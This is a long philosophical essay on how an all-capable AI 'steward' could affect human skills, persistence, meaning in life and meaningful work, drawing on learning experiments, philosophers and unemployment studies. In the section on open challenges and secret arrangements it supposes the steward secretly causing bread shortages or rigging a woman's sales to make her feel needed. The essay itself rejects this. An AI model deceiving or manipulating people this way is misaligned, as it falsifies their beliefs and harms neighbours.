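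The evidence about beginners is stronger because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had programmers learn Trio, a software library new to them. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that 52 programmers took part, mostly junior, and half had an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about the library and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance, so on average they learned a good deal less and saved little time.

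AI may also make people quicker to give up, as Yudkowsky feared reliable help would. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave people 12 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%. People who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

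Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI could help weak students reach three. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, they screened participants with a test taken beforehand instead. The gap in solving shrank to 71% against 77%, and the gap in skipping, 10% against 7%, was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for a loss of performance was therefore stronger than the evidence for a loss of persistence. The 61% who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst afterwards, solving 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect who they were.

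A field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Liu and colleagues cite, compared two kinds of help. Nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a guarded version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. Compared with pupils without AI, those using the ordinary chatbot had practice marks 48% higher, and those using the guarded version had marks 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The guarded version removed most of this harm, but the pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI. Hints seem to protect learning better than answers do, but good results with help are poor evidence of learning.

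### Which lost skills matter

People have lost many skills, such as shoeing horses and working out square roots by hand, without much regret. A steward that tried to preserve every human skill would have to withhold a lot of useful help, so it needs a way to tell which losses are serious.

One reason to keep a skill is that the help might stop. Suppose doctors who have never used AI find an adenoma in 28.4% of patients, and doctors who have come to rely on it find one in 34.4% while it is on and 22.4% while it is off. Patients are better off overall with the AI if it is on for more than half of the examinations. If it is never off, the doctors' loss of skill doesn't harm their patients. The case for keeping the skill therefore depends on how likely the steward is to fail and how bad a failure would be. It is strong for surgery, growing food and running a power station, where even a short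 interruption could kill people, and weak for bookkeeping.

People also need some skills to check the helper. If programmers who learn with AI are worst at finding errors, they are losing the ability they would most need to catch the AI's mistakes. Even a steward that was almost always right should want some people to keep these skills. Otherwise nobody could tell if it stopped being right, and people would lose whatever collective control they had over it. But only some people would need to keep them, and Ada needn't be one of them.

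Persistence matters for a different reason, which is that people need it to learn almost anything else. An adult who has forgotten how to add fractions can relearn it in an afternoon, but only if they are willing to be stuck for a while. Children who never acquire a skill are therefore more worrying than experts who lose one, because the experts have already learned how to learn. Schools already let children struggle with problems that a calculator could solve, and a steward could reasonably hold back hints in the same way.

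With adults, the steward should not decide this alone. Refusing to do Ada's accounts because the practice would be good for her would be paternalistic, especially if nobody else did accounts any more. The steward can tell her what she is likely to forget and ask which things she wants to be able to do herself. She may want her tax return done without ever seeing it, but want nobody else to touch her dough. The steward should then file the return and leave the dough to her, even when it can see that the loaves will not rise.

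## Meaning in a life where nobody's effort is needed

Suppose the steward leaves the dough to Ada and, after some practice, her loaves rise. Anyone in town can still get a better loaf from the steward for free within a minute. Ada has kept her agency, because her bread depends on her, but nobody would go hungry if she stopped baking. Some people would say her work no longer means anything.

### What meaning in life is

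Philosophers distinguish meaning in life, which one person's life can have more or less of, from the meaning of life, which concerns whether the human species has some purpose. Someone who thinks the species has none can still think that Einstein's life was meaningful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, most philosophers who write about meaning in life think it is good for its own sake and differs from both happiness and morality. Giving up years of comfort to nurse a sick friend may make someone's life more meaningful but less happy. Becoming an excellent dancer can add meaning without making the dancer a morally better person.

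The American philosopher Susan Wolf gave the best-known account of meaning. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that it comes from loving things that are worthy of love and actively engaging with them, such as by making, protecting or honouring them. One of her examples is staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume, which she does out of love rather than for her own benefit or out of duty. She doubts that there is much meaning in the life of a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand, or a woman whose world revolves around her goldfish, however absorbed they are.

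Subjectivists think being absorbed in what you do is enough for a meaningful life. Richard Taylor, another American philosopher, reimagined the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever. In his version, the gods take pity on Sisyphus and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would turn a dreadful existence into a very good one. Wolf objects that the stone-rolling is as futile as before.

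The philosopher Nomy Arpaly and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, both commenting on Wolf, think her standard of worth is unnecessary because no normal adult would be fulfilled by a life of watching goldfish. Haidt adds that such a standard could be used to sneer at people who breed horses. They may be right about people as they are now, but a steward might be able to change Ada as the gods changed Sisyphus, so that watching goldfish could fulfill her. If subjectivism is true, a steward could give everyone a meaningful life by injection. *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled* defends a subjectivist view that might avoid part of this result, because it holds that meaning lies in becoming more fulfilled, a process that one injection would presumably complete.

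Thaddeus Metz, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, is closer to the objectivist end. He thinks worthwhile activity can give a life some meaning even if it bores the person, though enjoying it or taking pride in it would add more. In *Toward a Theory of Great Meaning in Life*, Metz (2010) argues that great moral achievements, intellectual reflection and artistic creation all direct human reason towards fundamental matters, on which a great many other things depend. Darwin's theory, for example, explains a vast range of facts about living things.

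These theories differ on how much people would lose if machines did everything useful. For Taylor, Ada loses nothing as long as she loves baking. For Wolf, bread, music and friends are still worth loving, but Ada can no longer devote herself to feeding the hungry if nobody is hungry. Metz's theory implies the largest loss, because great meaning often comes from discoveries and reforms, and the steward may already have made them all.

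### The argument that a steward removes meaning

Someone who fears that a steward would leave life without meaning could argue as follows:

1. A life is meaningful only if the person achieves or contributes something.
2. People achieve or contribute something only if their own effort makes a difference.
3. If a steward can do everything better, nobody's effort makes a difference.
4. So under such a steward, nobody's life is meaningful.

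The legal philosopher John Danaher raised a similar worry on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). He wrote that if you hire someone else to do all the work, you have achieved nothing. A satellite navigation system still leaves you to do the driving, but a team of robots that catered to your every desire might leave you nothing to achieve.

The first premise is too strong. *Giving Your Life Meaning*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, defends a strict version of it, arguing that devoting your life to an aim gives it purpose, but only achieving the aim gives it meaning. Robert Adams, another of Wolf's commentators, gives the counterexample of the man who led the failed plot to kill Hitler late in the Second World War. The plot achieved almost none of its aims, but it would be very odd to call his life meaningless for that reason. His case shows that meaning can survive failure, but he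 was trying to stop something terrible, so it doesn't show that meaning can survive when nothing needs doing.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, offers a better reason to reject the premise. In *Deep Utopia*, he imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom accepts that lives there would lack something Metz's theory requires, because people could not produce value by pursuing the good. But they could still love and appreciate the good things around them, probably better than people can now, and Bostrom asks why that would not be enough.

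Appreciation might be enough for some lives. Someone who spends forty years learning to hear everything in Bach's music has done something worthwhile, even if nobody else benefits. This would probably satisfy Wolf too, since learning to listen that well is active. But many people want to do more than appreciate things, however well they do it. So the argument does not show that all meaning would disappear, though a steward might still take away a large part of it.

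### Achieving and contributing

The second premise treats achievement and contribution alike, but they depend on effort in different ways. Suppose Ada jumps into a river and pulls out a child one second before the steward would have done so. Her rescue took courage and strength, but it made no difference to whether the child survived.

The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process by which someone competently brings about a result. "Competently" means, roughly, that the person knows what they are doing, so winning a lottery doesn't count. *The Value of Achievements* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the value of the result can't explain the whole value of the achievement. A cure for cancer is valuable in itself, but merely standing on top of a mountain has little value, and people still admire those who climb one. Bradford thinks difficulty is what matters, because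 difficult tasks exercise the will, a characteristic human capacity. None of this requires that anyone need the result or that nobody else could have produced it more easily, so Ada's first good loaf is an achievement even if the steward could have made many better ones in the same time.

If effort were all that mattered, though, Ada could improve her achievement by carrying each sack of flour up the hill on her back instead of driving it. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that Bradford's account focuses too narrowly on the will, and that an achievement may instead fully exercise any of a range of human capacities. On this view, a poet whose best lines come easily would also get some credit. The broader account is a better guide for a steward, which should look for challenges that call on Ada's judgement, taste and imagination, rather than ones that only make her day harder.

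Contribution is easier to lose than achievement. Suppose a doctor cures 200 patients a year, and the steward would have cured the same 200 if the doctor had stayed at home. Each cure is an achievement, but her work has not increased the number of people cured. Many doctors would rightly be dismayed to learn this, because they took up medicine so that fewer people would be ill. So the second premise is true of the kind of contribution these doctors wanted to make, but false of achievement, at least if making a difference means changing how things would have turned out.

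### Being outperformed and being unnecessary

In reply to the third premise, Amodei says it is "very likely a mistake" to think a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't much mind. He might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, and it doesn't matter to him that somebody else is much faster. He expects people to keep spending years on very difficult projects, as they do now when they start companies or try to become film actors. He thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships anyway.

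This argument is convincing about being outperformed, but being unnecessary is a different problem. Amodei notes that people who are worse than others at everything can still contribute today through comparative advantage. For example, a hospital needs its second-best surgeon because the best one can't operate on everybody. A steward that could run as many copies of itself as it liked would not need either surgeon.

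Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, but people still have reasons to do things for themselves. Ada still has to exercise to get fit and study to learn Italian. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to use their leisure well could largely solve this problem. In deep redundancy, even these reasons disappear, because tiny robots could condition her muscles while she slept and a machine could edit Italian into her brain. He compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape, and asks what would do the same for people who no longer had such necessities.

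Deep redundancy would require technology far beyond anything that exists. In the shorter run, people may have the opposite problem. Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, expects the stakes of the coming changes to be so high that people will be exhausted by too much meaning.

Even in deep redundancy, the third premise is not quite true, because some goals specify how someone must reach them. Bostrom gives the example of golf in *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview. The golfer's aim is to get the ball into eighteen holes with a golf club, so a machine that dropped it into each hole would not help the golfer achieve that aim. He calls aims of this kind artificial purposes. People could adopt as many as they liked, and the steward could not achieve them on people's behalf.

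### A life of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits imagined a utopia where people have everything they could need, including all knowledge, so the only thing left to do is play games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A man who builds a house in this utopia could have had one instantly, and a scientist who investigates a question could have looked up the answer. Since both choose the slower way for the sake of the activity, Suits counts them as playing games.

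Thomas Hurka's *Games and the Good* (2006) explains why a life spent playing games might be worthwhile. A good game is difficult, and doing something difficult is valuable even if the result is trivial. Players also want the difficulty for its own sake, which is a fitting attitude towards something good. But Hurka thinks success in a game is less admirable than success at something equally difficult that produces a great good, such as medical research or political reform. If he is right, a life of games has the value of achievement but lacks the extra value of a contribution. A steward still should not preserve a disease to give researchers a nobler challenge, because the patients would suffer for it.

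Danaher considers two responses to this loss in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). In a "cyborg utopia", people would merge with machines to keep up with them and remain useful. In a "virtual utopia", which need not involve computers, people would give up trying to be useful and pursue games and other activities whose stakes they knew to be fairly trivial. Danaher prefers the virtual utopia, partly because becoming cyborgs might only prolong a competitive struggle that people could otherwise leave behind. Such a life could contain great skill, deep friendship and considerable courage, though critics may call it frivolous. Even a game that nobody needs can make its players need each other, as a football team needs its goalkeeper.

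A capable steward might also spoil games by predicting how people will perform. Astral Codex Ten's review of *Deep Utopia* imagines a computer that can predict from people's genes and training exactly how much they will ever be able to lift, and doubts that weightlifting would still be a sport. Such forecasts would spoil the suspense for spectators. They would matter less to someone who lifts weights to get stronger, and people who dislike forecasts could ask the steward not to share them.

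### Chess after computers

People may keep up an activity after machines surpass them at it, as they have with chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and today the best players have no realistic chance against a program on a phone. But Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022, and the following month it reported more than 10 million active members in a single day.

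Many members have more than one account or have stopped playing, and much of the growth came from the pandemic and from *The Queen's Gambit*, a 2020 television series about a chess prodigy. The figures therefore don't show that computers made chess more popular, only that millions of people are happy to play a game at which computers far outclass them. Players care little about a win unless it is their own. They study with chess programs but regard using one during a game as cheating, and Chess.com closes the accounts of people it catches doing so.

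Some of the best players may feel differently. Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. Unlike most people, he had played partly to be the best.

Chess is good evidence for Amodei's claim about being outperformed, but much weaker evidence about being unnecessary, because chess moves were never needed outside the game. Doctors and bakers have more to lose because other people need their work.

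### Open challenges and secret arrangements

Suppose Ada tells the steward that her days feel empty. The steward could openly set her a challenge, such as making bread for a feast from wheat she has grown herself, with no tools invented after 1800. It could secretly halt the town's bread deliveries for a month so that her neighbours have to rely on her. Or it could keep the deliveries going and secretly arrange for people to buy her loaves and praise them.

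| What the steward does | Does Ada's effort bring about the result? | Does she know why the task exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Sets an open challenge | Yes | Yes |
| Causes a shortage in secret | Yes | No |
| Arranges her success in secret | No | No |

The open challenge gives her a real achievement, and she can stop if she finds it a bit silly. It can't give her the sense that the town would suffer without her, and nobody claims that it can.

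The secret success is the worst of the three, because it leaves Ada as deceived as Kagan's businessman. On Bradford's account, she has not achieved anything by selling the bread, because her baking did not win the customers over. She is like a chess player whose opponent loses on purpose.

The secret shortage is harder to judge, because Ada does feed her neighbours. She works hard and well, and some of them would miss breakfast if she stopped. But a firefighter who found out that his chief had been lighting fires to make him feel needed would be appalled, even if he had put them out bravely. He wanted to protect people from danger, and they were in danger only because of him. Ada likewise wants to meet a need that would exist even if she weren't looking for something to do. The steward created this need for her benefit, so keeping that secret only makes her falsely believe she has what she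 wanted. It also leaves her neighbours short of bread for the sake of her morale.

If people learned that the steward had invented one shortage, they would wonder about every other hardship they had overcome, including the real ones.

The philosopher Kurt Baier had a related objection to the idea that life gets its meaning from a purpose assigned by God. He thought it degrading for a superior being to create people as instruments of its plan. Theologians have replies, but the objection has some force against a steward that gives Ada a part in its plan without asking her. It has less force against an open challenge, which she can turn down.

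Suits foresaw that people might want to be deceived. Towards the end of *The Grasshopper*, he suggests that most people could not bear to spend their lives playing games, so they would come to believe that their houses and discoveries were needed after all. Astral Codex Ten describes a more extreme case, in which someone chooses to live as Napoleon for a century with little or no memory of their previous existence. If Ada asked for something like this, the steward would not wrong her by keeping the secret. But before agreeing, she should understand that she would still be playing a game, and that forgetting this would not make her victories matter to anyone outside it. Smaller secrets are harmless. In a treasure hunt, for example, she knows that somebody hid the treasure for her even though she doesn't know where it is.

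Some challenges also seem to need real danger. Bostrom briefly suggests areas without the usual rescue services, where someone who fell into a crevasse on Everest would die. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if the climber changes her mind and calls for help. The steward should rescue her. Climbers already carry satellite phones and the climb is still difficult, and anyone who thinks the option of rescue makes it less meaningful can choose not to call.

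### Being needed by other people

Other people can give Ada purposes that are less artificial than a game. In Bostrom's simplest case, one person wants a second person's wishes satisfied, and the second wishes that the first would do something personally, so a machine can't do it instead. Astral Codex Ten finds some versions gimmicky, such as a friend who pledges to be sad unless you climb Everest, but ordinary life has better examples. A couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding want the friend's own words, and would be disappointed with a brilliant speech that the steward had written. If Ada's grandmother hoped her descendants would remember her, a machine can't remember her on Ada's behalf.

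The strongest case is a parent. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that a robot might be better than a parent in some respects, but that replacing the parent would lose the value of continuing that particular relationship. He thinks this could be a loss even if the robot looked exactly like the parent and nobody noticed. Bi would bet that most people would not hand over their children completely, even to an AI that was better at changing nappies, teaching and comforting them.

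A steward could therefore meet every practical need and leave these relationships intact, but it might prevent new ones from forming, because people often become close through small acts of help. Suppose Ada needs a ladder. Today she might borrow one from the man next door, return it with a loaf of bread, and attend his daughter's wedding ten years later. If the steward delivers a ladder within a minute, she may never learn his name. The steward could also become better company than her friends. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for the podcast, mentioned a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but no longer felt that way about all her friends.

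The steward can tell people about each other's needs and let them respond first, rather than pretend to have run out of ladders, which would be another secret obstacle. If Ada breaks her leg, it could ask whether she would like her friends to know that she needs meals. They might bring five of the week's twenty-one, and the steward could supply the other sixteen. She would never go hungry, and her friends would have a real reason to visit. If a need is urgent, such as a bleeding wound, the steward should help immediately instead of waiting for a neighbour to respond.

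This works best for people who already have friends. Today a rude but competent plumber can be sure that somebody will need him, whether or not they like him. If the steward mends every pipe, only people who want him in particular will need him, and there may be none. The steward could introduce him to people and help him become better company, if he wanted that, but without tampering with their wishes it could not guarantee that anyone would come to care about him.

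## Meaningful work when machines do it better

If the steward mended every pipe, a plumber would lose his customers, the daily use of a skill, the satisfaction of keeping houses dry, and perhaps his workmates and his standing in the town. People often say that paid work is a source of meaning as well as income, but *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) points out that they use "meaning" inconsistently, for anything from a sense of purpose to self-fulfilment. Before deciding whether to leave useful work to people, the steward would need to know what work gives them and whether they could get it another way.

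### What work provides besides pay

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* defines work as the deliberate attempt to produce goods that others can enjoy or consume. Work doesn't have to be paid, so looking after an elderly father counts. Sunbathing isn't work, because you can't hire anyone to do it for you. Subjectivists and objectivists disagree about what makes work meaningful much as they do about what makes a life meaningful.

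Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, avoid much of this dispute by listing four things besides pay that people want from their jobs. They show with examples that a person can have one of these goods and lack most of the others:

- *Excellence* is developing a skill and producing something good with it. The young Karl Marx had it when he was grappling with difficult ideas, although he was lonely, unrecognised and unsure whether he would ever contribute anything.
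- *Social contribution* is doing something useful for society. A lonely gravedigger can see that her work is necessary, even if it takes no great skill and nobody thanks her.
- *Community* is doing things together with people on fairly free and equal terms. A team that makes cheap decorations can have it, especially if the members organise the work themselves.
- *Social recognition* is the esteem of other people. A comedian can win it with sexist jokes that he doesn't find very funny himself.

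Gheaus and Herzog argue that people have a claim to these goods because most people want at least some of them and nobody can buy them. So if a society is rich enough to meet basic needs, it is unjust to organise jobs in a way that prevents people from finding these goods either at work or outside it. The argument depends heavily on time, since most people have to earn a living and have few hours left after a full working week to become excellent at anything else. They therefore accept that a universal basic income would weaken the claim to find these goods in a job.

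A steward that gave everyone a good income and plenty of free time would weaken it further. Ada could become an excellent baker in her own kitchen, find community in a choir and win recognition for her singing. But free time would not help her contribute if the steward had already met every need. This could be a serious loss. *Good Work* argues that in most cases people will want to work, and to develop themselves through work, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others.

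### The argument from autonomy

Some philosophers think work matters because it shapes what people can do in the rest of their lives. Schwartz (1982), in *Meaningful Work*, begins with Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where one man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, and so on through eighteen operations. Such workers never decide what to make, how to make it or how fast to go. They are "in effect paid for blindly pursuing ends that others have chosen". As Gheaus and Herzog summarise her argument, people who never get meaningful work become unable to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Schwartz concludes that a society that respects everyone's autonomy must not employ anyone in jobs like these.

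The philosopher Beate Roessler also defends meaningful work by appeal to autonomy. In *Sinnvolle Arbeit und Autonomie* (2012), she observes that most current political theories treat theorising about the value of work as unnecessary or impossible, partly because people value such different things. On accounts like hers and Schwartz's, work is meaningful to the extent that people enter it freely, use their own judgement in it and can pursue some aims other than their employer's.

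This argument gives a steward a strong reason to take over the making of pins. It gives much less reason to find jobs for the unemployed, because someone with free time can make plans and learn from mistakes by running a choir or building a boat. The argument matters most for people who keep working alongside machines. *Meaningful Work and Achievement in Increasingly Automated Workplaces* (Parmer, 2023) describes the worry that automation will leave them with duller tasks that do less good. If the steward chose Ada's recipes, set her ovens and told her when to knead, her job would be much like making pins.

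### Fair shares and the case against work

Suppose Ada wants interesting work, while her brother would rather have a dull, well-paid job and spend his evenings fishing. If the government makes every firm offer interesting jobs and wages fall as a result, her brother pays for something only Ada wants. In 1987 Richard Arneson argued that this would be unfair. On his view, a just society gives people fair shares of resources and does not favour one idea of the good life over others that are just as reasonable. Ada could then accept lower pay for a more interesting job if she thought it worth the money.

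Arneson later changed his mind. In *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited* (2009), he considers people who have come to need meaningful work through prudent, blameless choices. If they can't find it, their lives go badly through no fault of their own. Fairness may then require society to compensate them, and Arneson thinks the most sensible compensation might be the work itself. (Russell Keat, whose views he was criticising, responded in *Reply to Arneson* partly by defending Arneson's 1987 position against his 2009 one.) A surgeon who trained for fifteen years before anyone foresaw the steward would have a strong claim of this kind. Someone who grew up with the steward would have a weaker one, because they could plan a different life from the start.

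Gheaus and Herzog reply to the 1987 argument by pointing out that ordinary labour markets also favour some ways of life, especially those of people who care mainly about money. Similarly, a steward that left people nothing useful to do would suit Ada's brother much better than the surgeon. Whatever the steward did, it would affect people unequally, but that would not entitle it to make Ada's brother work.

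John Danaher (2019) argues in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* that it would be good for work to disappear. He accepts that many people enjoy their jobs and does not think they are deluded, but he objects to the system of work as a whole. Taking a job makes sense for each person, but when everyone does it, the result is bad for most of them. Employers get arbitrary power over workers, jobs become less secure, the rewards are very unequal, and work takes over people's time and thoughts. He also thinks people could live better without work if they all shared fairly in what the machines produced. A full-time job takes 1,500 to 2,500 hours a year, which people could otherwise spend with their families, asleep or outdoors.

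Most of these complaints are about having to earn a living. Danaher defines work narrowly, as activity done for an economic reward, so he would not object if Ada baked for her neighbours without needing the money. But he recognises that machines able to end unpleasant jobs would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering. His answer is again a life of games, so even if he is right about jobs, people would still lose much of their chance to contribute.

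### A village without work

The best-known study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929. More than two years later, researchers went to see how the villagers were living. In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel call the men's unlimited free time a "tragic gift". Borrowing from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. Of 100 men, 88 were not wearing a watch, although 31 of those had one at home. One man listed what he had done hour by hour, and for the end of the morning he could write only "In the meantime midday comes around." The researchers classed 23% of families as unbroken, 70% as resigned and 7% as broken.

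The villagers of Marienthal had lost their money as well as their work, which weakens the village as evidence that human beings need work, though people often cite it for that. Three quarters of the families were living on unemployment payments. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, while broken families had 19 to 25. Some of the most energetic villagers had also emigrated before the researchers arrived, which would make those who stayed look more resigned.

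Poverty doesn't explain everything, however. A serious political newspaper offered unemployed readers a special price of four groschen, yet it lost 60% of its subscribers between 1927 and 1930. A lighter paper with the same politics cost ten groschen and lost only 27%. The women of the village were just as poor as the men, but only about one sixth of them stopped at least twice as they walked down the main street, compared with about two thirds of the men. The women had no wages, but they still had households to run, and other people depended on what they did each day.

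Marie Jahoda later developed a theory of what the men had lost. She thought that employment has one obvious function, earning money, and five "latent" functions that nobody intends: it structures people's time, brings them into contact with others, gives them a collective purpose, confers status and keeps them active. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of earlier studies to test this theory. Unemployed people reported less of all six benefits than employed people did. Each of the six helped to predict mental health even after allowing for the other five, and together they accounted for 19% of the differences in mental health between people. Poor mental health may cause some of this link, since a depressed person may find it harder to feel useful or stay active.

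Comparing retired and unemployed people helps separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income. Retired people reported nearly as little access to the latent functions of work, such as structure and purpose, as unemployed people did, but they were not similarly short of money. So a comfortable income does not by itself provide these functions. However, the comparisons did not measure whether retiring had made people unhappy.

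Status seems easier to keep without a job than the other benefits of work. *The need for work*, a survey of 998 Germans, found that students, homemakers and retired people had less structure, contact, purpose and activity than employees, but their status was not significantly lower. People do not look down on pensioners for having no job. If the steward did everyone's work, people would have little reason to look down on anyone else for not having one.

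### Eight hours a week and a thousand dollars a month

People may get much of the benefit of work from only a few hours a week. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues used surveys of about 85,000 British people from 2009 to 2018 to track how each person's mental health changed when their working hours changed. They scored mental health from 0 to 36 and controlled for health and household income. Unemployed men who began working eight hours a week or less gained 1.11 points on average, compared with 1.78 for those who began working 36 to 40 hours. The figures for women were 0.93 and 1.16. Working a day a week or less therefore gave men about 60% of the full-time gain and women about 80%.

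There were exceptions. Men who had been out of the labour force, for example through illness, showed no clear gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours, and a few hours of work did not clearly raise women's life satisfaction. The researchers also controlled for household income but not for status, so some of the benefit may have come from no longer being unemployed in a country where most people have jobs.

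Kamerāde and colleagues suggest sharing out the hours when jobs are scarce. If a steward left 80,000 hours of useful work a week to a town of 10,000 adults, 2,000 of them could work full time and the rest not at all, or everyone could work eight hours. The second arrangement looks much better on this evidence, at least for work that people can learn quickly. It would suit bakers better than surgeons, who need constant practice.

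An American trial tested the effect of money on people who could still find jobs. It grew out of OpenAI head Sam Altman's belief that AI may replace so many workers that some form of basic income becomes necessary, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The trial, reported by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month.

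Those who got the money worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and their jobs did not get better. They reported higher wellbeing than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third. *Key Findings*, published by OpenResearch, the organisation behind the trial, adds that the money led people to regard work as more important, even though they did slightly less of it. Lottery winners also cut back on work, arguably by less than in this trial according to two studies, though a third found a larger reduction.

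The trial suggests that extra money alone does not make people lastingly happier, and that most people don't stop working as soon as they can afford to do a little less. It doesn't show how they would feel if nobody needed their work. The payments were too small to live on comfortably, they ended after three years, and nearly everyone in the trial still had neighbours, friends and relatives with jobs. No group in these studies has lived with secure incomes, no jobs and no shame about being jobless, as people in a steward's society might. Retired people come closest, and the evidence from them gives some reason to expect that many people would lack structure and purpose unless they found them outside work.

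### The surgeon and the baker

A steward could respond by leaving people some useful work that it could do better itself. Whether it should depends mainly on how much worse off this would leave everyone else.

Suppose a surgeon performs 200 difficult operations a year. Four in every 100 of her patients die, but only one in 100 would die if the steward operated. If the steward leaves the operations to her, about eight of her patients will die each year instead of two. Her work gives her excellence, community and recognition, and it may be the centre of her life, but none of this could justify six extra deaths a year, because her patients come to her to get well.

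As a compromise, the steward could watch and take over whenever something went wrong. If this brought the death rate down to 1.1 in 100, there would be one extra death every five years. That is a much smaller loss, but the patient who died would have gained nothing from the arrangement. Hospitals already let trainees operate when a senior surgeon might do slightly better, because future patients will need experienced surgeons. With a steward, that reason would justify only enough human surgery to keep people able to operate if the steward fails.

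Consent can change the answer. If an adult understands the odds and still wants a human surgeon, the steward should let him take the risk, because it is his own. Probably few people would choose this, and the steward must not choose it for a child or an unconscious patient. It owes the surgeon a great deal, including honesty about the figures and help in finding another use for her knowledge, but it must not sacrifice patients' lives to keep her operating.

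Ada's bread is a bit heavier than the steward's. Anyone who eats it loses very little and can easily see what they are getting, so the steward should let her sell it to whoever wants it. That may not be enough to keep her useful. If the better loaf is always free, her customers may leave one by one, even if they would all be sorry to see the bakery close.

The whole town could have this problem. Suppose each person gains 10 points from being useful to the others and loses 4 from accepting bread, chairs and haircuts slightly worse than the steward's. The table gives one person's total.

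| What this person does | If the others buy from one another | If the others use the steward |
|---|---|---|
| Buys from neighbours | +6 | −4 |
| Uses the steward | +10 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, each person gains 4 points by using the steward. But if everyone uses it, each person ends up with 0 points instead of 6. The townspeople might therefore reasonably agree to make certain things for one another and ask the steward not to supply those things. This agreement would be like a Ulysses contract for a town, and the steward should respect it as long as people can revise it.

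Ada's brother would object that he doesn't care about being useful, so he loses 4 points under the agreement and gains nothing. Arneson made this objection in 1987, and it is a good one. The town could meet it by letting him keep using the steward. A few such exemptions would do little harm. If most people wanted one, the arrangement would collapse, but that would be strong evidence that most of them valued being useful less than assumed in the table.

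Many jobs fall between surgery and baking. Pupils might learn arithmetic a little more slowly from a human teacher than from a machine, and unlike Ada's customers, they are too young to agree to this. Their parents could accept a small delay if the children gained something else from being taught by a person, but not just to keep the teacher busy.

### The make-work objection

The philosopher John Rawls thought that a lack of opportunity for meaningful work undermines people's self-respect, so a just society may have to employ those who can't find it elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the doubt that these jobs could prove unfulfilling. The doubt is greater when everyone knows that a machine could do the job better and immediately. Critics can argue that make-work, meant only to keep people busy, loses its point once the workers find out that this is its purpose.

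The objection is right about some jobs. If the steward asked one man to dig holes and another to fill them in, both would have a reason to get up in the morning and some company. In Marienthal that might have been worth having. Marie Jahoda went back there in late 1933 and saw the government's work scheme. Although she strongly opposed the authoritarian regime that ran it, she argued for the scheme because she thought only work of some kind could counter the villagers' resignation. But people with money and a steward's help could get structure and company from a choir or an evening class. The holes also contribute nothing to anyone. *What Is Meaningful Work?* argues that meaningful work must be complex and must involve the worker in what it contributes, and digging these holes fails on both counts.

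Ada's bread is different because people eat it. The town needs bread, but it doesn't need Ada to bake it. Most workers today are replaceable in the same way. If a baker in a large city retires, her customers walk to the next shop, but few bakers think this makes their work pointless.

A critic can answer that today somebody has to bake, so each baker does a share of a necessary job, whereas with a steward no human has to. This difference is real, and it is why the town's agreement matters. Once the neighbours stop taking the steward's bread, breakfast depends on Ada and the other bakers again. The critic may call this need artificial, since the town could end it tomorrow. But suppose a village runs its own fire brigade although a nearby city has offered to do the job equally well. When the volunteers put out a fire, they really do protect their neighbours, even though everybody knows about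 the offer. Their situation is very different from that of the firefighter whose chief lit the fires, because nobody has deceived them and the village chose to rely on them.

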